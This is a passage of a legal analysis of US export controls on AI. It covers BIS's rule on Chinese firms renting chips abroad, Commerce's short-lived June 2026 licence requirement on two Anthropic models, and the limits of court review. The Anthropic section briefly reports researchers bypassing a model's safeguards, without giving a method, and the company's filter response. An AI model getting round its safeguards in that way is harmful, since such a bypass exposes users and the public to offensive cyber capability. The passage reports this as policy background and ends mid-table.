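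This is a low threshold for a rule about training advanced models. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than six years to perform 6 × 10^25 operations, the amount needed to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, and a few hundred chips can do a lot of that. They can also train smaller models or fine-tune a large one.

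TPP measures speed, not total work. On its face, the threshold would cover a customer that rented 800 H100s for a day but not one that rented 700 for a year, even though the second would get over 300 times as much computing.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centers, because BIS adds up their computing power, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centers are "linked" if they are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. It is less clear whether an operator must also add up the computing power it provides to unrelated Chinese customers. The preamble to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A cautious operator would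 count all Chinese customers together until BIS clarifies the point.

The control also appears to leave out Nvidia's H20, because that chip falls just outside 3A090. BIS's April 2025 letter to Nvidia required a license to ship H20s to Chinese companies, but not to ship them to a Malaysian company that rents them to Chinese customers. A foreign data center could therefore run models for Chinese companies entirely on H20s.

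It is harder to say whether using a model through an API counts as access. The words "direct or indirect access" could cover a Chinese company whose prompts to a model in Malaysia take a thousand H100s to answer. The data center's operator could argue that the customer gets text, not computing power. That argument is reasonable for a service shared by thousands of users, but less so if the operator has reserved a block of chips for one customer.

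BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it thought they did not pose the same security threat. The exclusion suggests that BIS expected the control to cover some finished services as well as training, since otherwise a running recommender would hardly need an exclusion. It also creates a problem for operators, because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model.

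### Licensing the chip, not the rental

Under the rule, whether a chip shipment needs a license depends on how the chips will be used. When a server maker in Taiwan ships H100s to a data center in Malaysia that will rent out their computing power, the chips are the regulated item and the shipment is a reexport. The shipment needs a license because of the planned rental, but BIS does not have to show that the rental is also an export.

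The Act supports this approach. It lets the Secretary of Commerce list end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy, and restrict exports, reexports and in-country transfers of controlled items to those uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

Most end-use controls indirectly regulate activities that BIS has no power to regulate directly. For example, BIS can refuse to let a machine tool go to a factory that makes missile parts, even though cutting metal is not an export. A critic could object to BIS regulating a service in this way, but the power to list end uses would mean very little if BIS could consider only the shipment itself.

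The better objection is that the listed use is too broad. BIS justifies the control by the risk that advanced models will help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but the control applies to a Chinese logistics company as much as to a military contractor. BIS can reply that it can't tell from outside what a tenant is training and that case-by-case review lets harmless projects through. The exclusion for recommender systems helps BIS show that it tried to keep the rule narrow, but other harmless businesses can ask why they didn't get an exclusion too.

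The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. That seems right, because renting out a chip still does not count as exporting it, but the provider or its supplier may now need a license because of who rents it.

### Chips that are already in place

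The theory is weaker for a data center that received its chips and signed its Chinese customers before the rule. If such a data center already provides a significant volume of computing power and wants to continue, BIS requires it to get a license within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions".

It is unclear what this license would authorize. The chips have already arrived, and an in-country transfer requires a change in end use or end user. A data center that keeps serving the same customer in the same way makes no such change. The Act's definition of an in-country transfer is exhaustive, so BIS has little room to add continued use to it.

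The penalty BIS chose partly avoids this problem, because the Act clearly gives BIS power over future shipments. BIS can refuse to license the operator's next order of chips or add the operator to the Entity List. An operator that planned to keep buying Nvidia chips would probably apply whether or not the law required it. A fine for failing to apply would be much harder to defend.

The legal status of the original shipments is also in dispute. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, which already required a license to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If "for" is read broadly, a Malaysian company that bought chips to serve a Chinese tenant needed a license all along. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about earlier deployments significant but open to challenge.

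If the original shipment was unlawful, an operator that knows this may violate the EAR by continuing to use the chips, because the EAR forbid anyone to use, store or service an item knowing that it was involved in an earlier violation. BIS seems to have recognized this problem in its May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies, where it told "bona fide" data center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

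Operators have the better argument that, before the new end-use control, the older requirement did not cover chips bought to serve Chinese tenants. BIS told companies in 2009 that supplying computing power was a service outside the EAR, and Wiley writes that before November 2026 the controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in restricted countries. BIS would also have had little need for the new control if the older requirement had already covered those chips.

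### A later change of customer

If a data center buys chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license before the volume becomes significant. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale.

The Act's definition of an in-country transfer fits this case fairly well, because the chips' use has changed from banking to training AI models. BIS would have more trouble arguing that the end user has changed, because the EAR define an end user as someone who receives and ultimately uses an item, and the tenant never receives the chips.

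"Running a commercial data center" is too general a description of end use to support an argument by an operator that its end use has not changed. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that switched from vaccines to biological weapons could say that its end use was still running a laboratory.

The control is harder to apply if a Chinese company buys the Malaysian bank that rents the chips. The chips would then serve a company with a Chinese parent, even though the operator has done nothing and may not know about the deal. The control depends on knowledge "at the time of the transaction", and no transaction in the chips has taken place. BIS would have a stronger case if the operator renewed the contract or supplied more capacity after learning about the new parent.

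### Data centers in the United States

The new control does not apply when the Singapore firm rents chips in Oregon. BIS's preamble refers to data centers "wherever located", but a license is required only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and a rental in Oregon involves none of these. Even chips shipped there from a factory in Taiwan are imports.

Oddly, these controls may make it easier for a Chinese company to rent a large cluster in the United States than in Malaysia. The government can defend the difference by pointing out that it can inspect an American data center, subpoena its records and arrest its managers. But the difference also follows from the legal theory behind the rule, which depends on a chip's movement abroad and so can't restrict remote use of a chip that stays in the United States. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce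 the power to restrict that use.

### Military and weapons uses

BIS can use older controls against some of these rentals. In May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The guidance explained that a license may be necessary when someone knows that the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It described three situations:

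- A company exports advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
- A provider that already has the chips puts them to that use.
- A US person supports the training, for instance by working for the provider.

The third situation rests on the Act's separate power over US persons' activities, which applies even if no chip moves. It can apply to the Oregon data center and to an American engineer working for a Malaysian provider, although the provider itself is not a US person if it is a foreign company operating abroad.

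These controls have no 12-million threshold, so even a small cluster can trigger them. They are weak because they apply only if someone knows what the model is for, and a tenant training a model for military intelligence is unlikely to tell the operator. Under the November rule, the operator only needs to know who the tenant is and how much computing power it uses, which is much easier to find out. This probably explains why BIS wanted the new rule even though the guidance covered the most dangerous cases.

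### The five additional countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who the data center's tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. This requirement mainly addresses the smuggling of chips into China, whereas the end-use control addresses chips that stay in the data center.

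Chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this destination requirement if the exporter files certain reports, but not from the end-use control.

Treating companies differently based on where they are headquartered makes some sense, because an American parent has more to lose from a violation and is easier to punish. It also gives American cloud providers an advantage over Malaysian competitors. Security alone does not explain that advantage well if a Malaysian company has equally good safeguards, but BIS can approve its license application.

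The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. This is looser than the Act, which directs the Secretary to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy when using its powers. The rule does not prevent the Secretary from consulting all three, and doing so would make a designation safer.

BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. These restrictions would need another legal basis, since the Act's general powers concern exports.

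The rule also leaves chip designers in countries subject to the license requirement fewer ways to overcome BIS's presumption about advanced chips made in foreign factories. Without this change, a Chinese-owned designer in Singapore might have found it easier to have a chip made in Taiwan than to buy one from Nvidia.

### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese-owned tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 4,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan for a new data center near Johor Bahru. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai AI company wants to rent 1,000 of them, and the server maker knows this.

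The shipment needs a license for two reasons. The buyer is in Malaysia and has no American parent, so the destination requirement applies to all 4,000 chips. The end-use control also applies, because the tenant's share is about 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million. This control covers the tenant even though it is a Malaysian company, because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

Even before the new rule, the subsidiary would have needed a license to buy the chips itself, but it could avoid that requirement by renting instead. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the license requirement to November 2023.

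Now suppose the subsidiary rents only 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, and the data center has no other customers with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. The end-use control does not apply, although the server maker still needs a license to ship to Malaysia. A year later, the subsidiary asks for another 200 chips, which would bring its total to 14.2 million TPP. The Malaysian operator has to get a license even though no new chips arrive, because BIS treats the change in use as an in-country transfer.

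The operator would not need that license if the tenant used the chips only for a shopping site's recommendations. If the operator knew that the tenant was training a model for Chinese military intelligence, it would need a license at any volume.

If the data center had opened in 2025 with the same tenant renting 1,000 chips, the operator would have until 17 February 2027 to get a license for the existing service. The operator could argue that the Act required no license because nothing had changed, but it would risk losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

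### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the President, wrote the rule. Agencies often help write each other's rules, but they rarely announce that another department wrote one.

The Treasury and Commerce departments were in a public dispute at the time over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of the company over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might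 have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

It is unclear how much of the text Treasury wrote. Before the press release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing the rule, citing two people familiar with the process. Commerce could have been finishing another department's draft, or the press release may overstate the role of the other departments.

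The legal risk seems modest. Congress gave the underlying power to the President, who can tell Commerce what policy to adopt, and BIS issued the rule under its own name. A challenger would have to show that the Secretary of Commerce merely signed someone else's decision, even though the Act requires the Secretary to determine which end uses are a threat. The press release gives that argument some support. But the Secretary can adopt another department's draft after considering it, and the Act does not forbid help from Treasury.

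Treasury's involvement does not add to the powers behind the rule. If the government had used IEEPA instead, it would not have needed to base the control on the movement of a chip.

### Criticism and replies

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for not giving evidence for its choice of each country. The government may be unable to publish intelligence or details of an open investigation, and there is some public evidence for Singapore and Malaysia. ABC News reports that Singapore's government had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, but that does not explain the choice of Brazil. BIS could at least describe the kind of evidence it used, which would also show the other four governments how to get off the list.

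Bureaucracy Times also asks whether better enforcement of the existing controls would have worked as well as new licenses. That is a fair question about smuggling, since someone willing to lie about a chip's destination may also lie on a license application. But BIS had little to enforce against rentals unless it could show a military or weapons use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

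Another criticism is that the controls could hurt American companies. Well before the November rule, Cremean warned that limiting remote access would probably also limit AI development in the United States. The rule avoids some of that harm by exempting American companies from the five-country requirement and not covering domestic data centers. But foreign operators will have to trace their customers' ownership, and some may find it simpler to buy Chinese chips. How many do so will depend partly on how quickly BIS handles license applications.

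The rule also fits poorly with the administration's policy on direct sales. Since January 2026, a company in China has been able to seek case-by-case approval to buy H200s, and the same company's rental of 1,000 H100s in Malaysia now gets the same kind of review. The government can argue that this treats sales and rentals alike and lets officials see who is using the chips. Refusing the rental after approving the sale would be harder to justify, because a data center in Malaysia can cut off a tenant, while Nvidia has no similar control over chips it has already delivered to China.

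## The June 2026 license requirement for two Anthropic models

Five months before the data-center rule, the Commerce Department tried to restrict two AI models directly. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. It had cited the emerging-technology provision and an EAR rule about foreign military intelligence, but neither fits a requirement covering every foreign person well.

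### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A week before the release, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before launch. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and that Anthropic had given the government an early look at the model.

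The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. This included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he warned of criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says the requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter.

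Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

The letter may not have required this. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce policy adviser, wrote that it "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reported. According to HEAL Security, the letter covers sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Under BIS's opinions, answering a customer's prompt is none of these. Commerce probably did mean to restrict access, because Lutnick's next letter was about which partners could "access" Mythos 5. Anthropic also had good reason not to rely on a narrow reading, because the penalties were criminal.

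### What the government and Anthropic say happened

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that the government learned of it, but they disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who described the order as a last resort, said the finding amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein recounts. The administration also said Anthropic had not responded seriously when officials raised the problem.

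Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that it knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic later reported that several less capable public models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules. It argued that the standard Commerce had applied would stop every developer from releasing new models.

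If weaker models could already do the same things, the Amazon finding by itself gave a foreign spy very little. The government may have been more worried about what someone would find next. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Finding one way past the safeguards is some evidence that others exist, although no tester had found one that unlocked the model's full range of cyber abilities.

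Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own model-testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, their finding counts against the claim that the danger justified an immediate worldwide restriction, though even very strong safeguards can leave a risk that officials consider too high.

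### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick partly lifted the requirement on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list of approved organizations had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

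The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a license to use Fable 5. The two versions share an underlying model, so treating them differently makes little sense if that model was the controlled item. It makes more sense if Commerce was thinking about customers, since Mythos 5 goes to vetted organizations and Fable 5 to anyone with an account. Commerce seems to have been regulating access to a service, which is the part of an AI business that the Act fits least well.

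On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) identifies three commitments by Anthropic in the withdrawal letter:

- to look for security risks and deal with them,
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases,
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

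Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised to report serious weaknesses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

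Commerce never issued a license, although these promises resemble license conditions. The Act lets the Secretary attach conditions to a license for a controlled export, but it gives no separate power to demand changes to a product or early access to models that do not exist yet. The promises therefore depend on Anthropic's consent and on the possibility of another letter. If the June requirement was unlawful, Commerce obtained the promises partly by threatening something it had no power to do.

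### Whether the agencies had identified the technology

Commerce's first legal ground was section 4817(b)(1), the part of the emerging-technology provision that permits interim controls. Commerce can impose such a control by letter to one company, because FindLaw's text of the section gives this kind of notice as its example of an interim control.

However, the section allows these controls only on technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process. No public record shows that any agency had put Fable 5, Mythos 5 or a class of models like them through that process, and the two models had been on the market for three days. BIS's 2018 request for comments on AI had not led to an identification either.

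Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July makes a secret identification unlikely, though still possible in theory. Kessler did not mention the letter in his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), but committee members asked about it. According to S&P Global, he answered that no interagency review had taken place or was needed, because is-informed letters do not "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as license applications.

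Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether the letter had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. An assessment by CAISI could be good evidence of danger, but it is one department's work, and section 4817 calls for the President to lead a process with several departments.

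Executive Order 14409 comes closer to what the section requires. The order gave national security and cybersecurity officials 60 days to develop tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", but only ten days had passed when Lutnick sent the letter. The order's review process is also voluntary, and no public comment period had taken place.

The four House members who questioned the process in the 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo cite section 4817(b)(2)(B) for the interagency and public notice requirements, but those are in subsection (a). The paragraph they cite poses a different problem for Commerce, because it requires the Secretary to consider existing lists of restricted countries and the technology's likely uses and users when deciding how strict a control should be. Commerce could have considered these factors and still chosen a worldwide requirement,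 but applying the same control to Canada and North Korea does not suggest that it did.

The word "interim" also implies that something more permanent will follow, but Lutnick set no end date and did not promise a rule. This would have been a serious objection if the letter had stayed in force for a year. It matters much less because the requirement lasted 18 days.

### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

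The other ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which requires neither an identified technology nor an interagency process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this rule to keep American items away from the military intelligence services of certain countries. The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran and North Korea.

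A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items to support such an organization.

Under paragraph (a), an exporter needs a license if it knows that an item is intended for one of these uses or users. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a license even without that knowledge, by notifying a company that it needs one for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" because of an "unacceptable risk" of such use or of diversion to it. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list.

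The Harvard Law Review essay finds it odd that Commerce used this rule to restrict all foreign nationals, and notes that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce could answer the second objection fairly easily because the rule also covers end users. If a GRU officer obtained the model, Commerce would not need to show what the officer did with it.

The worldwide scope is harder to justify, but BIS could argue that every foreign account carries some risk of diversion. For example, a GRU officer could open an account in the name of a Portuguese design studio, and Anthropic would see only a Portuguese customer. The rule covers Russian military-intelligence users "wherever located", but a company that cannot check nationality cannot distinguish this studio from a real one. BIS could decide that the risk is unacceptable until the company can screen its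 users. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities provided a factual basis for a finding of risk, but calls a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent".

This argument would turn a rule about a few countries' spies into a power over all foreign trade in any product a spy might want. The word "specific" is there to prevent that. In the text, it describes the exports, while the item can be "any item", which weakens any argument Commerce might make that naming two models is specific enough. BIS's 2025 letter to Nvidia was much closer to the ordinary meaning because it covered certain chips going to D:5 countries or companies headquartered there.

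The argument also does not fit the license requirement well. An officer who can pose as a Portuguese designer can pose as an American one, but the letter did not require a license for Americans. It also covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office, even though Anthropic presumably knows who its engineers are. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement, which suggests that it had not found a particular danger in them.

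The license process would not have helped much. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the section's only license exception is for the US government. These terms are sensible for a sale to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. If applied here, they would also mean a presumption of denial for a Canadian hospital that wanted to use Fable 5. Applying for individual licenses was also unrealistic because Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users.

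Section 744.22 could support a narrower letter covering users in the listed countries and customers elsewhere who show signs of a link to those countries' military intelligence. Even that letter could cover API customers only if using a model remotely counts as an export.

Commerce seems to have combined the worldwide scope of the emerging-technology provision with the speed of section 744.22, which requires no identification of the technology. But the emerging-technology provision does require one, and section 744.22 concerns only certain countries' military intelligence. Citing both does not help unless at least one supports the whole requirement by itself.

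### The control list entry that Commerce did not use

When Lutnick sent the letter, the control list still had an entry for model weights, the Diffusion Rule's ECCN 4E091. The entry remained in the regulations until November, although BIS was not enforcing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the entry's status correctly, while Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat the Diffusion Rule as already rescinded.

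The letter was not based on this entry, and enforcing the entry would have achieved much less than the letter. Even if the models were above the training threshold, Anthropic could have kept employing foreign engineers and sent the weights to a British company under a license exception. It could also have served customers worldwide through its API, because the Diffusion Rule did not restrict API access. The entry would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too, and Commerce would have revived part of a rule it had publicly called "ill-conceived".

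An individual notice avoided all of this, because section 744.22 applies to unlisted items as well as listed ones. For the notice to apply, the models still had to qualify as items, and access to them had to count as an export. Mayer Brown calls treating access as an export a novel position.

### How lawyers judged the letter

The first legal commentators had not seen the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. On 15 June, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", assuming that Commerce was relying on its usual power to send is-informed letters. Rozenshtein thought a ban on all foreign access would still need a preventive justification, which depended on whether Fable 5's filters worked. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write a proper framework if the government was going to switch frontier models on and off.

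Egan likewise accepted private letters as routine in a Just Security article, but also questioned the choice of Anthropic as the target. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, so people wondered whether the government was singling it out. Egan suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models had the same problem.

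Commentary after publication was more skeptical. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the legal basis "appears novel and uncertain". It finds no better basis in other powers the government might have used. For example, a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to communications technology was aimed at imports. Mayer Brown sets out two readings of the letter. On the broad reading, any company selling AI over the internet might need licenses for foreign customers and staff. On the narrow one, BIS was concerned only with what these models could do in offensive cyber operations. The narrow reading is easier to defend, but a letter based on it should have restricted dangerous outputs, not ordinary use.

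### The best defense of the letter

The letter is easiest to defend as a restriction on copies of the models. If weights are an item, sending them abroad is an export, and a copy of Mythos 5 would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. The service could run it without Anthropic's filters or monitoring, and nobody could take it back. If Phillips-Robins is right about the drafting, the letter mostly restricted the transfer of such copies.

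The defense of applying the license requirement to ordinary customers would have to rest on urgency. Officials had learned of a way past the safeguards of a very capable model, and by their account Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The company could not separate dangerous foreign users from harmless ones. Commerce chose a temporary stop, eased it within two weeks for organizations it trusted, and ended it once Anthropic had a better filter. The letter did not restrict American users, but they lost access because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

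Section 4813(a)(15) of the Act may have given Commerce a better source of authority than the two provisions it cited. It lets Commerce notify one person that an export needs a license, without a list of countries or an identification process. The House members asked whether Commerce was relying on this power too. If so, a worldwide requirement would need only a purpose that the Act recognizes, such as preventing attacks on critical infrastructure.

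This is a reasonable defense of a short pause while engineers fix a problem. It is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees because, as Rozenshtein points out, shutting them out could exclude people needed for the repair. It also does not answer the main objection about customers, because urgency can justify acting without a public rule but does not make a reply to a prompt an export. Commerce had told companies for years that remote use was not an export.

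### Other developers since June

On the day Lutnick partly lifted the Mythos 5 requirement, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. HSF Kramer cites reports that the government had asked for a staggered release. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and no export control letter to the company has become public. The license requirement imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier gave OpenAI an obvious reason to agree.

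At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary process. Kessler replied that developers who ignore the executive order's process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. His answer is hard to reconcile with the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. It also assumes that BIS has the power claimed in the June letter.

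Kessler also called the restrictions a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models. When asked whether there would be public rules for the whole industry, he answered, "I think that’s going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

On 3 August, five senators asked the administration for its legal authorities and criteria (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked whether it would use export controls again to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, and what authority officials have to request changes to a model while raising the prospect of export controls. The senators warned that sudden restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June shutdown. One share price is weak evidence of such a shift, but the Act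 directs officials to consider such effects on American competitiveness.

By early December 2026, BIS had not published a rule on access to AI models. Its November rule dealt with chips and removed the control list entry for model weights. No similar letter to another developer had become public either, but BIS sends such letters privately, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can use that data to identify foreign users, it could obey another order restricting their access without cutting off Americans, and Commerce would find such an order easier to impose.

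## How far courts can review export controls

Courts have never considered most of the doubts about Commerce's power over models and remote use. A company that raised them would start at a disadvantage because Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law that lawsuits against federal agencies usually rely on. A court might therefore have to leave a control in place even if it thought BIS had misread the Export Control Reform Act.

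### The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act

Section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code (*Administrative procedure*) exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The only exceptions are for civil penalties for ordinary export violations or for taking part in certain foreign boycotts.

Congress has exempted export controls from the APA since 1949. The Export Administration Act of 1979 exempted them from the same APA sections as the present law, but softened the exemption by declaring that Commerce should publish export rules in proposed form and take comments where practicable. Congress dropped that declaration in 2018. The Freedom of Information Act, which is technically part of the APA, still applies to export controls, but the 2018 Act separately keeps most license information confidential.

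The exemption removes a challenger's right to comment on a rule before it takes effect. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but nobody can use the APA to make it do so.

A challenger also loses "arbitrary and capricious" review, in which a court asks whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation. Such review would have mattered a great deal in June 2026, because Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reason why the restriction was necessary, and courts applying the APA usually set aside unexplained orders.

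The APA also provides a cause of action, meaning the legal right to sue, and the government's consent to be sued. Without the APA, a challenger has to find both elsewhere.

### Ultra vires review

The main substitute is ultra vires review, in which a judge asks only whether an agency plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Courts did this long before the APA. The government's immunity from suit does not block these claims, because courts treat an act outside an official's powers as the official's own, not the government's.

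The leading example of a successful claim is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had forbidden the federal labor board to put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board combined them without a vote and admitted that it had exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court allowed the professionals' suit even though the labor statute gave them no right to sue.

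Agencies rarely break the law so openly, and the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) is more typical. In 2017 BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations for unlicensed shipments of aircraft parts and other equipment to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute on the Entity List. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name matched the list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that a company can't "aid and abet" a violation it doesn't know about.

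The court disagreed. Congress had required willfulness for criminal penalties but not for civil ones, and in a 1993 case about Iran Air the same court had upheld strict liability for "causing" a violation. The judges also deferred to the executive on national security.

FedEx's other argument matters more for AI companies. FedEx pointed out that Congress had withdrawn only APA review, and asked the court to apply something close to the ordinary standard. The D.C. Circuit refused because that would have allowed the lawsuit Congress had ruled out. A challenger has to show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

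Eleven days later, the D.C. Circuit decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the case about the Xinjiang spinning mill. Besides its claim about the Secretary's residual power, Changji argued that BIS had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before BIS lists a company. The court doubted that ultra vires review covers breaches of an agency's own regulations. Even if it does, the court added, judges may not use it to examine the evidence for a listing or the quality of the explanation.

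The Supreme Court took an equally narrow view in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas and a local landowner sued, but the relevant statute allows only a "party" to the licensing proceeding to sue, and the Court held that neither qualified. They also made an ultra vires claim, arguing that they could sue anyway because the commission had no power to issue such a license. The Court answered that allowing the claim would create an easy way around the limits Congress places on review. An ultra vires claim can succeed only if the agency acted entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute.

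### How the objections to AI controls would fare

Under this test, the strongest legal objection to a control may have little chance in court. A challenger has the best chance if the Act states the limit as a clear prohibition.

| Objection | Where the limit comes from | Prospects on ultra vires review |
|---|---|---|
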